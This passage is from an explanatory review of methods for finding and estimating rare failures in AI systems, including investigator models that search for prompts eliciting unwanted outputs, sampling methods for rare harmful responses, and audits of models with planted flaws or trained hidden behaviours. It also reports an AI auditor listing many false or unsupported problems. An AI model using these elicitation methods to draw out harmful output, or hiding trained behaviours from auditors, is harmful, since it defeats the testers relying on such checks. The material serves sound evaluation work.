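| Runs to the first failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction in runs | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
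| Time for random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time for guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Even counting the time to train the predictor, the guided search was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 runs, more than the humanoid's entire training used, for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once. A developer who stopped earlier could easily have concluded that it never fell.

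Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of rerunning the starting positions that had caused failures in training. On the humanoid, this often found failures faster than random testing, but one of the five versions had learned to handle all of those positions while still falling from others. The predictor can suggest positions that never came up in training. However, it depends on the final system failing in similar ways to its earlier versions, so it would be of little help if late changes to the training introduced a new kind of failure. Outside testers would also need the training records, which developers may not share.

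### Language-model investigators

Searching for prompts is harder than adjusting a simulator, because there are far more possible prompts and changing one word can completely change the meaning. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained one language model, the investigator, to write prompts that make another model produce a chosen kind of response. Their target was Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

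The training has three steps:

1. The researchers collect ordinary prompts and the target model's responses. They train the investigator on the reverse task, so that it reads a response and writes a prompt that could have led to it.
2. For each unwanted response, the investigator writes several prompts. The researchers measure how probable each prompt makes the response, and train the investigator to favour the more effective ones.
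3. They repeat the second step with a penalty for prompts like those from earlier rounds. Without the penalty, the investigator tends to rely on one trick, such as asking the model to repeat a sentence.

In words, the investigator's score is

success + *β*₁ × variety − *β*₂ × unnaturalness.

Success is the log-probability of the unwanted response, variety measures how much the prompts differ from each other, and unnaturalness measures how improbable they are as ordinary text. The weights *β*₁ and *β*₂ set the balance between these three terms. If the researchers have only a description of the unwanted behaviour, one model first writes a response that fits it, and the investigator then searches for a prompt that leads to that response.

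Li and colleagues tested the investigator on 3,600 false answers to questions about common misconceptions and 3,804 descriptions of abnormal behaviour from a psychiatric manual. One abnormal behaviour was a response suggesting that the model had unwanted thoughts and tried to suppress them through repetitive actions. With 25 prompts per target, at least one prompt worked for 85% of the false answers and 81% of the abnormal behaviours. Pooling 75 prompts from three rounds of training raised the success rate for false answers to 93%.

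An investigator that had completed only the first step succeeded on 82% and 76% of the targets, so the later steps added only a few percentage points. The judge was the same Llama model as the target, and it may have shared some of the target's misconceptions. The percentages describe the best of many attempts and don't estimate how often the model makes such errors in ordinary use.

Many of the successes are probably not gross errors either. One answer was that the colour of a matador's cape provokes the bull, a mistake many educated people make. Another prompt described being bitten by a vampire, and the model's answer was that an enzyme in vampire saliva alters the victim's DNA. This would be absurd as medical advice, but a reader could reasonably take the prompt for the start of a story.

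The second step requires the probability that the target model assigns to a response, so a tester who sees only the text of its answers cannot use the method directly. A different kind of search needs only the answers. *VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model to find weaknesses in a small one that answers questions about images on a phone. The larger model writes questions aimed at suspected weaknesses, grades the answers, and updates a list of weaknesses before the next round. It takes more images from the collections where the small model fails most often, but a fixed exploration fraction of 35% keeps it sampling the others too.

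The list began with weaknesses the researchers had suspected. Over several rounds, the larger model rewrote every entry and added new kinds of failure, including hallucinations and gibberish arithmetic. Such a search can therefore find failures that experts wouldn't think to test for. But the larger model also graded the answers and rated how severe the failures were, so people should check its findings before relying on them.

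### ProbeAgent and tasks with many steps

AI agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as editing files or handling a customer's request. To test one, a search program has to create a whole working environment. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts with a benchmark task that the agent has failed and builds a new task with its own files, instructions, reference solution and checker. If the agent fails the new task, a language model reads the record of the run and proposes a cause.

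The researchers tested 22 combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that manages the model's context and actions. ProbeAgent generated 347 environments from 14 starting tasks and collected 1,244 explained failures, though one run can contain several. It then grouped failures with similar causes and wrote 536 descriptions of what the failures in each group had in common.

ProbeAgent's grouping shows that one kind of bad outcome can have many causes. In a set of 961 failures, 264 fell under "incomplete" in a fixed list of eight categories, but ProbeAgent spread those 264 across 163 groups. Some agents planned the necessary action but stopped before taking it, so they created nothing. Others kept researching until the run ended and never wrote the requested file. Any supervisor would immediately reject both results, but a developer would probably need a different fix for each.

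Related agents were more likely to share failures. Four of the nine pairs that differed only in harness or model version had at least one group in common, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs. Some errors therefore remain after a model update or a change of harness.

The number of groups depends heavily on the settings. ProbeAgent sorted the 961 failures into 505 groups, but without its rule against merging loosely related failures it formed only 23, one of which contained 650 failures. A much stricter setting produced 665 groups, only 38 of which contained more than one failure. The 536 descriptions are therefore not a count of separate faults. The descriptions do seem fairly accurate. Two people who checked 30 failures accepted the assigned description 90% of the time and rejected a similar but wrong one 83% of the time.

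Generated tests can be faulty. In 1,451 attempts to build a task, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates because the reference solution failed or because an agent that did nothing would have passed. A reviewing model then rejected another 638. In 255 attempts, the checker enforced a requirement that the instructions didn't mention, and in 92 the instructions were impossible to follow as written. Without this review, many reported failures would have been errors in the tests.

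### Inputs that nobody would send

A search program looks for the inputs with the highest score, and absurd inputs may score as well as ordinary ones. Suppose a hospital tests a system that ranks patients' messages by urgency, and the search finds that the system rates "My son has swallowed bleach" as routine if 40 semicolons follow the sentence. The output is a gross error, but no parent would write that message. Critics can object that testers learn little about real use from a long list of such failures.

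One reply is to limit the search to likely inputs, as adaptive stress testing does. But the most likely path to a failure can still be extremely unlikely. Lee and colleagues judged many of their near-collisions to be very rare in practice, including one in which one aircraft turned sharply while the other descended fast. Their statistical model also overestimated how often aircraft suddenly dive towards another aircraft, partly because the simulated pilots did not receive the early traffic alerts that real pilots do. The published example with the highest calculated likelihood had an aircraft turning while it climbed at more than 80 feet per second, which they also considered very rare. Someone who knows the field still has to review the findings, though the likelihoods help to rank them.

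Uesato and colleagues used a stricter limit, drawing every starting position from the range the system had trained on. Each failure they found could therefore have occurred in a random test. This answers the objection to the extent that the range matches real use. A tester defines the range in a simulator, but a hospital would have to estimate it from real messages.

When testers have no good model of how likely an input is, they can at least require inputs to look natural. Pei and colleagues allowed DeepXplore to brighten or darken a whole image, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. A darker image is plausible, but the patches are less so, because the program places them where they disrupt the system most, while real dirt lands by chance. The unnaturalness penalty used by Li and colleagues has a similar weakness. It discourages gibberish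 but still allows readable prompts that hardly anyone would write, such as the vampire prompt, which was fluent and melodramatic but began with the number 155 for no obvious reason.

A tester can check nearby inputs without modeling how likely each one is. The hospital's tester can delete the semicolons, reword the sentence and change the poison. If the system still rates the messages as routine, the semicolons were irrelevant and the weakness affects messages that parents might really send. If the error disappears without the semicolons, the tester can give it a low priority.

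ProbeAgent automates a similar check. For a proposed cause, it builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change other details, such as the subject or file format, and runs the same agent on them. Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations in this way:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks | 20 (17%) |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 (22%) |
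| It recurred in none | 48 (40%) |
| Too few new tasks to decide (fewer than three) | 25 (21%) |

An error that recurs in most of the new tasks is probably not a quirk of the original input. If it never recurs, the original task may have been unusual, or the language model may have identified the wrong trigger. The new tasks cannot show how common the suspected trigger is in real use, because all of them contain it.

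## How often will a rare gross error occur in use?

As with the staged construction closures, a targeted search alone cannot show how often an error will occur in use, because that also depends on how common the inputs that trigger it are. Suppose a hospital's system for ranking messages rates one in 100 messages about poisoning as routine. If one message in 10,000 is about poisoning, the error occurs once in a million messages, but if such messages are a thousand times rarer, it occurs once in a billion. The search could find the same misrated message in both cases.

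An error that occurs in one response per million can still matter when a system is heavily used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, the error would occur about 2,500 times a day.

### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to run the system on *n* inputs drawn at random from real use and divide the number of failures by *n*. If the true rate is *μ*, the standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of *μ*, is

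√((1 − *μ*)/(*nμ*)) ≈ 1/√(*nμ*).

Since *nμ* is the expected number of failures, the tester needs about 100 failures for a standard error of 10%. That takes about 100 million runs if the system fails once in a million runs, and 100 billion if it fails once in a billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for the one-in-a-billion case. Nearly all of the runs succeed, and the tester learns very little about the failures from them.

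### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in real use, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the system makes the gross error on *x* and 0 if it does not. The rate in use is

*μ* = Σ *p*(*x*) × *h*(*x*).

The tester draws inputs from a different distribution, *q*, in which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

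*μ* = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

The right-hand side is the average value of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*) for inputs drawn from *q*. The tester can therefore draw *n* inputs from *q*, give each failure the weight *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), add up the weights and divide by *n*. A failing input that is 1,000 times more common in the test than in real use counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average the estimate equals *μ* if *q* can produce every failing input that occurs in real use.

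Suppose a dose recommender makes a gross error on two kinds of patient record and no others. Newborns on dialysis make up 0.6 records in a million, and patients who weigh over 300 kg make up 0.4 in a million, so the true rate is one in a million. The tester builds a test distribution in which 6% of records are newborns on dialysis and 4% are patients over 300 kg. Both kinds are now 100,000 times more common than in real use, so each failure has a weight of 1/100,000. In 1,000 draws, the tester should see about 100 failures, and the estimate is

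(100 × 1/100,000)/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The standard error is about 9.5%. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 times as many runs to do as well.

### When the test distribution misses failures

The result depends on the tester knowing about both kinds of failure. The table shows the estimate from 1,000 draws if the test distribution properly covers only one of them.

| Share of newborns on dialysis in the test | Share of patients over 300 kg in the test | Typical estimate (true rate: 1 per million) |
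|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 1.0 per million |
| 10% | None | 0.6 per million |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.6 per million in 90% of attempts, about 4.6 or more in the rest |

In the second row, the estimate stays near 0.6 per million however many records the tester draws. The calculated standard error is still about 9.5%, so the tester cannot tell from the results that 40% of the failures are missing.

In the third row, the test distribution can produce every failure, so the estimate is right on average. But 1,000 draws contain no patient over 300 kg about 90% of the time. When one does appear, it has a weight of 0.004, which adds four failures per million to the estimate. Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If the system fails on a share *r* of the test draws, the squared relative standard error is

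(1/*n*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *χ*²/*r*],

where *χ*² measures how far the mix of failures in the test differs from the mix in real use. In the first row of the table *χ*² is zero. In the third it is about 160, which raises the standard error from 9.5% to about 127%. A tester who tries to estimate *χ*² from the draws will usually get it badly wrong, because the failures that contribute most to it are the ones the test rarely produces.

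The searches described earlier can suggest which failures *q* should cover, but to make an estimate, the tester also has to know how probable each input was under the procedure that produced it.

### Rare outputs from language models

A language model may answer the same prompt correctly thousands of times and then make a gross error. Importance sampling can estimate how often this happens, with *x* as the output and *p*(*x*) as the model's probability of producing it. The 2026 papers on this mostly study harmful responses or artificial events, but the mathematics applies to any output a judge can recognise as wrong.

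*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 requests that the models should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with fewer than about 1,000 answers per request, but less safe with more.

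Angell and colleagues built *q* by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which made harmful answers more common. They then brought *q* closer to the original model, for example by letting the altered model write only the start of an answer and the original model write the rest. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the runs. With 500 runs, they could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000, while 500 plain runs would usually produce no failures at that rate. They also found that harmless rewording could change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

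This approach requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, which may be unavailable if the behaviour is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem with a method called iterative unalignment, which trains an altered copy of the model to serve as *q*. Training rewards the copy for moving towards the failure, as measured by a signal the tester chooses. If the failure is an agent deleting important data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command. A penalty discourages the copy from departing too far from the original model, and it grows when the outputs' weights become too uneven. After training, the tester draws new outputs from the copy and weights them as usual.

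The researchers tested the method on events whose probability they could establish independently, such as a particular word appearing in the output. For words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. For more common events, training can make the method less efficient than plain sampling. The table gives results for outputs from GPT-2 Small that contain three particular words in a set order. The target was an estimate within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of attempts.

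| Rate of the event | Plain runs needed | Runs needed after training | Overall gain, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017× |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42× |
| 3 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4× |
| 5.8 in a million | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6× |
| 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35× |

Both models in the study are very small by current standards, and the reduction in runs was generally smaller on the larger one. The researchers also had a good training signal for each event, which a tester looking for a complicated failure may lack.

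*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, combining samples from several distributions with different degrees of bias. The method cuts a text at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours unusual texts. Yang and colleagues tried it on their word events, with somewhat more computing time than their own method used, and it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

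### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting methods divide a rare failure into a chain of more common events. Suppose a self-driving car in a simulator hits a pedestrian in one run in a million. The car must first come within some distance of the pedestrian, then within a shorter distance, and so on. If *L*₁, *L*₂, … are these distances, in decreasing order, and the last is zero, then

P(collision) = P(gap ≤ *L*₁) × P(gap ≤ *L*₂ | gap ≤ *L*₁) × … .

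The tester starts with 1,000 random runs, keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps, and sets *L*₁ to the largest gap among them. The tester then makes 1,000 new runs by copying and varying those 100, while keeping every gap at or below *L*₁. The variations must preserve how likely each situation is in real use. The tester again keeps the 100 runs with the smallest gaps. If one run in ten is kept at each step, six steps reach an event with a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

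Six steps of 1,000 runs would give a standard error of about 23% if the runs were independent. Reducing this to 10% would take about 32,000 runs, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same survivor resemble each other. Splitting also depends on a score that rises as failure approaches. If some collisions begin with a large gap that closes suddenly, the early steps will discard most of the runs that would have led to them, and the estimate will usually be too low.

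Liu and colleagues apply a form of splitting called weighted ensemble sampling to text as a model writes it. The program starts many answers with equal weights and, at intervals, groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to fail. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that each group has about the same number. The answers in a group share its total weight equally. For example, if ten of 1,000 answers look risky, their combined weight is 0.01. If the program turns them into 100, each has a weight of 0.0001. At the end, the program adds up the weights of the answers that failed.

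This estimate is right on average however the program sorts the answers, but poor sorting makes it unreliable. In one test, the failure was a toxic story, which a small story-writing model produced about 12 times in a million. The best version sorted early drafts by the model's internal activations and later ones by a toxicity score. It needed a little less than half as many samples as plain sampling (a gain of 2.16×). Sorting by the toxicity score alone required about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling (0.38×), probably because the first few words of a story seldom show whether it will become toxic.

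Weighted ensemble sampling takes all its text from the original model, so testers can reuse the same samples if they later widen their definition of a failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, the versions that used internal activations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference rate. Samples reused from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because that method had concentrated on the original kind of failure.

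### How to score the estimates

Some estimators return zero for very rare events, and many common ways of scoring them then break down because they divide by the estimate or take its logarithm. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that stays finite. For a true rate *μ* and an estimate *m*, it is

∫ (*t* − *μ*)/(*t* + *ε*)^*α* d*t*, from *t* = *μ* to *t* = *m*.

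The small constant *ε* keeps the penalty finite when *m* is zero. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, so an estimator minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its best estimate. The setting *α* controls how heavily the rule penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With *α* = 1.5 and a very small *ε*, a tenfold underestimate gets the same penalty as a tenfold overestimate. With *α* = 2, the underestimate's penalty is about 4.8 times as large as the overestimate's.

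Parulekar and Liu used this rule to compare their own splitting method, which works on a model's internal activations, with three earlier methods. Each method estimated how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next word, with rates from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Two of the earlier methods, which search for inputs, often returned zero for the rarest words. The third, quadratic logit decomposition, tended to overestimate. With *α* = 1.5, the new method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With *α* = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did best, because the rule then penalizes overestimates only lightly. A developer who fears a missed danger more than a false alarm might reasonably choose quadratic logit decomposition, even though it is less accurate. All three models had only one to four layers, so the ranking may differ for larger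 ones.

### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

Even an exact failure rate for one prompt does not show what will happen across millions of different prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test inputs to forecast the risk in a much larger deployment. They start from an input's elicitation probability, the chance that the system produces the unwanted behaviour when run on that input. This probability can be small but above zero even if no test run on the input has failed.

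The forecast has four steps:

1. The tester measures the elicitation probability *p* of each of *m* test inputs.
2. The tester converts each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier inputs.
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores. A share of about *k*/*m* of inputs scores at least as high as the *k*th highest, so the tester fits a straight line, ln(*k*/*m*) = *aψ* + *b*, to these ten points.
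4. For a deployment with *n* inputs, the tester extends the line to the score that only one input in *n* should reach, *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and converts it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of cases that score above a high threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises.

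Suppose that a tester has 1,000 inputs, that the riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and that the tenth riskiest has one of one in a million. If the ten scores lie on a straight line, the forecast is as follows:

| Number of inputs | Score of the riskiest | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
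| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

These figures describe the single riskiest input and not the average failure rate. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of inputs above a chosen elicitation probability, and the chance that at least one failure occurs when each input runs once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

The chance of at least one gross error in use can be high even if no single input is very risky. If each of 100,000 inputs has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a gross error, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

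The researchers tested their forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information that the models should withhold. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test inputs. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

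| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest input | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 test inputs) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest input were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been very far off. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. This is a substantial advantage for the line, because underestimating risk before a release is more dangerous than overestimating it.

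Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact response, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the riskiest input in that test was only 0.17. The deployments they simulated were at most about 1,000 times larger than the test set. A forecast from 1,000 inputs to a billion would extend the line much further than anyone has checked, and the line's slope depends on ten values.

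The forecast also assumes that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Developers can try to ensure this by drawing test inputs from records of past use or a small trial release. But people who want to misuse a model change their requests when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for the model. Either way, the riskiest deployment inputs may be of a kind the test set did not include.

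Angell and colleagues combined this kind of extrapolation with importance sampling, and could predict both average and worst-case risk on untested requests. Importance sampling makes whole responses more practical to use, because plain sampling needs many runs to measure a small elicitation probability.

### Where to spend repeated runs

A tester who cannot run every input thousands of times has to decide which inputs to repeat. An input with an elicitation probability of 1% has a 95% chance of producing no failures in five runs, but only a 22% chance of producing none in 150.

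Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared running 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each with running them 150 times each. With 150 runs, the overall share of unsafe responses hardly changed, but the number of prompts with any failure at least doubled.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
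| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Five runs per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the average rate on this test set, but not to find the prompts responsible for it.

The researchers then trained a program on the results of the five runs to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. It used only the wording and meaning of the prompts. Among the 10% of prompts it ranked as riskiest, hidden failures were 2.54 times as common as in a random selection for Qwen and 1.87 times as common for Gemma. A much simpler rule, ranking prompts by their similarity to those that had already failed, did nearly as well, with ratios of 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma. A tester with a limited budget could start with this rule.

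Some of these hidden failures may be false alarms. An automatic judge labelled the responses, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 80% of a sample of 200. If a judge wrongly flagged just 0.5% of the safe responses to a prompt, 150 safe responses would have a 53% chance of including at least one false alarm. A person should therefore check each flagged response before counting it as a failure.

### What an outside tester lacks

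An outside tester can usually run a system and judge its outputs, but often cannot see its internal workings or records of how people use it. The table shows how this limits which methods the tester can use.

| Method | What the tester needs besides a way to judge outputs | Can an outsider usually do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Realistic inputs and a very large number of runs | Only for fairly common errors |
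| Importance sampling over inputs | The probability of each failing input in real use and in the test | Only with good data on real use |
| Importance sampling over outputs | The model's output probabilities and a way to alter the model | Only with open-weight models |
| Splitting in a simulator | A realistic simulator and a graded failure score | Yes, if the developer provides the simulator |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | A way to pause and continue unfinished answers, and a score for them | Sometimes, but the best versions also use internal activations |
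| Forecasting from elicitation probabilities | Test inputs that match real use, and output probabilities or many repeated runs | Partly, at a high cost |
| Ranking inputs for repeated runs | A few runs on each input | Yes, but this finds failures and does not estimate their rate in use |

A hospital that buys a dose recommender can't see inside the model, but it has its own patient records. It can count how many of its patients are newborns on dialysis, test the recommender on many such records, and multiply the failure rate by these newborns' share of all patients to estimate how often such errors will occur in use. This is a simple form of importance sampling that works on a black box. However, more test runs will not correct an error in that share. If such patients are twice as common as in the records, the true rate of these errors is twice the estimate.

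## How much does a search that finds nothing prove?

A search that finds no gross errors is good evidence of their absence only if it would probably have found one. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its dose recommender makes a certain kind of gross error, and a search for that error then finds nothing. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an error after the search = odds before × P(clean result | error) / P(clean result | no error).

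*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this ratio to calculate how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The table applies it to three searches the hospital might run.

| How often the search reports an error if there is one | How often it reports one if there is none | Chance of an error after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 10% | 44% |
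| 90% | 85% | 40% |

The search in the last row finds errors as often as the one in the first, but it also raises false alarms about most sound systems, so its result is weak evidence of whether a system is sound. Kaur therefore objects to evaluations that publish only how often an attack succeeds. People can fix this problem by checking each report. If they dismissed every false alarm, a search with no confirmed errors would lower the chance of a gross error to 9%.

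The same ratio applies to a test on random inputs. Suppose a system fails on either 1% or 0.5% of inputs, and both rates seem equally likely. After 520 inputs without a failure, the chance that the rate is 1% falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chance of the higher rate falls only to 44%.

Repeating a search helps if the repeats are independent. Two clean results from the search in the first row would lower the chance of an error to about 1%. But according to Kaur, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed.

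### Testing a search with planted flaws

To measure how often a search succeeds, someone has to run it on systems with known errors. Kaur calls such a system a positive control and points out that AI laboratories routinely build them but almost never publish the success rate. A full test has four steps:

1. The testers take several working systems and put one known flaw into each of several copies.
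2. They mix the flawed copies with clean ones under labels that reveal nothing.
3. The auditor searches every system and reports any errors.
4. The testers compare the reports with their list of planted flaws, and count how many flaws the auditor found and how many reports were false.

The testers should decide what counts as finding a flaw before the search begins. Otherwise a vague report, such as "unreliable for older patients", could pass as a success.

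The resulting detection rate applies only to flaws like the planted ones. *AuditBench* (2026) trained hidden behaviours into 56 language models and had an AI agent audit them. The agent's success varied greatly with the training method. It did better on models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents than on those that had learned it from demonstrations. Training the models more thoroughly not to confess made the audits harder still.

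### An audit of 32 stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a planted-flaw test on models trained with real patient data from the public records of the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Each model used 25 facts, such as the patient's age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, to predict either death within six months or the combined outcome of death or dependency at six months.

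For each of the two outcomes, they trained four kinds of model. Two were fairly transparent: a logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each input, and an explainable boosting machine, which does the same but lets each contribution follow a stepped curve. The others were gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and a neural network. They also made three flawed copies of each of the eight clean models, for 32 models in all.

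The flaws changed a prediction's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted chance of the outcome. Lowering the log-odds by 1 turns a risk of 50% into 27%. Each flawed copy had one of three flaws:

- **An under-predicted subgroup.** The log-odds were 1 too low for patients who met two or three conditions, such as women who had lost half of their field of vision.
- **A reversed risk factor.** A factor that doctors know to be harmful, such as old age, lowered the predicted risk.
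- **An implausible step.** The log-odds jumped up or down by 1 at an arbitrary value. In one model, for example, the risk dropped abruptly above the age of 78.

Some of these flaws caused gross errors. In one model, reversing the effect of unconsciousness changed the log-odds of unconscious patients by 3.85 on average, enough to turn a 90% risk of death or dependency into 16%. Other flaws were harder to see in a single prediction. A doctor who was shown a risk of 27% instead of 50% for one patient might not notice the error, although the pattern across patients was clearly wrong.

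The auditor was GPT-6 Astra. It could send code to a tool that returned a model's log-odds for any patients the auditor invented, but it saw neither the patient records nor the inside of the model. Its instructions did not mention planted flaws. Before the first run, Liu and Yang noticed that the tool's error messages exposed the layer of software that added the flaw, and they fixed this. After these runs, they screened all 1,219 tool calls and found no attempt to look inside a model.

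GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times in separate sessions. A typical session took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls. A program then judged the reports by rules the researchers had set in advance. For example, a subgroup counted as found only if at least half of all patients in the reported or planted group were in both groups. The researchers also wrote a script that searched for flaws without a language model.

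| Planted flaw | Runs in which GPT-6 Astra found it | Models in which the script found it |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 69 of 72 (96%) | 24 of 24 |

All three misses were on the same model, in which the researchers had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are. This was the smallest reversal, since the factor's average effect in the clean model was 0.29, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the other reversed factors.

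The three runs on each model always agreed, so a second or third run never found a flaw that the first had missed. Liu and Yang therefore treated the 72 runs as 24 independent trials, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

The script found every flaw, and none of its 45 reports was false, but it had advantages over GPT-6 Astra. The people who wrote it knew the three kinds of flaw, gave it a list of ten risk factors with the known direction of each one's effect, and had it measure effects in the same way as the judging program. GPT-6 Astra had to devise its own search and supply its own medical knowledge. Testers who already know what kind of flaw to expect can evidently find it with a short program.

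### Why most of the reported problems failed the check

GPT-6 Astra reported far more problems than the researchers had planted. A program could check 1,089 of the 1,132 reports against the models, and 655 of those (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to shift the model's average prediction by at least 0.25 in log-odds, which would turn a 50% risk into 56%. A report of a reversed risk factor passed if the factor lowered the predicted risk on average.

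After seeing this result, the researchers sorted the failed reports by what the models actually did:

| Finding on the model | Failed reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The effect was there on average, but below 0.25 | 412 | 63% |
| The effect was there for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 12% |
| The program did not find the effect | 164 | 25% |

Nearly all of the 412 small effects were steps in the boosted trees and the explainable boosting machines. These models build every prediction out of steps, so a risk that should rise smoothly with age rises in jumps. GPT-6 Astra measured individual steps and listed them as problems. Their median size was 0.15, which would turn a 50% risk into 54%. Most of the failed reports therefore accurately described effects too small to matter much. But the researchers set no minimum size for this group, and one in eight of the steps was smaller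 than 0.05.

The 164 effects that the program did not find make up 15% of all checkable reports. Some may be fabricated, and others may hold only for the particular patient GPT-6 Astra made up to test them.

The false reports make it hard to tell a flawed model from a clean one. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 17.3 problems per run on clean models and 10.0 on flawed ones. If a hospital treated any listed problem as an alarm, the alarm would go off in at least 96% of runs on flawed models and 88% of runs on clean ones. The order of the list helps only a little. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, and the first one passed the check in only six of those. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check every reported problem on the model before a person reads it.

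In the clean models, GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 relationships that a doctor would not expect. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A standard regression scan produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. After the researchers dropped relationships that the training data did not support, the two methods did about equally well (33% and 30% held). As with the enzyme predictions, most of the surprising patterns in the models were not discoveries.

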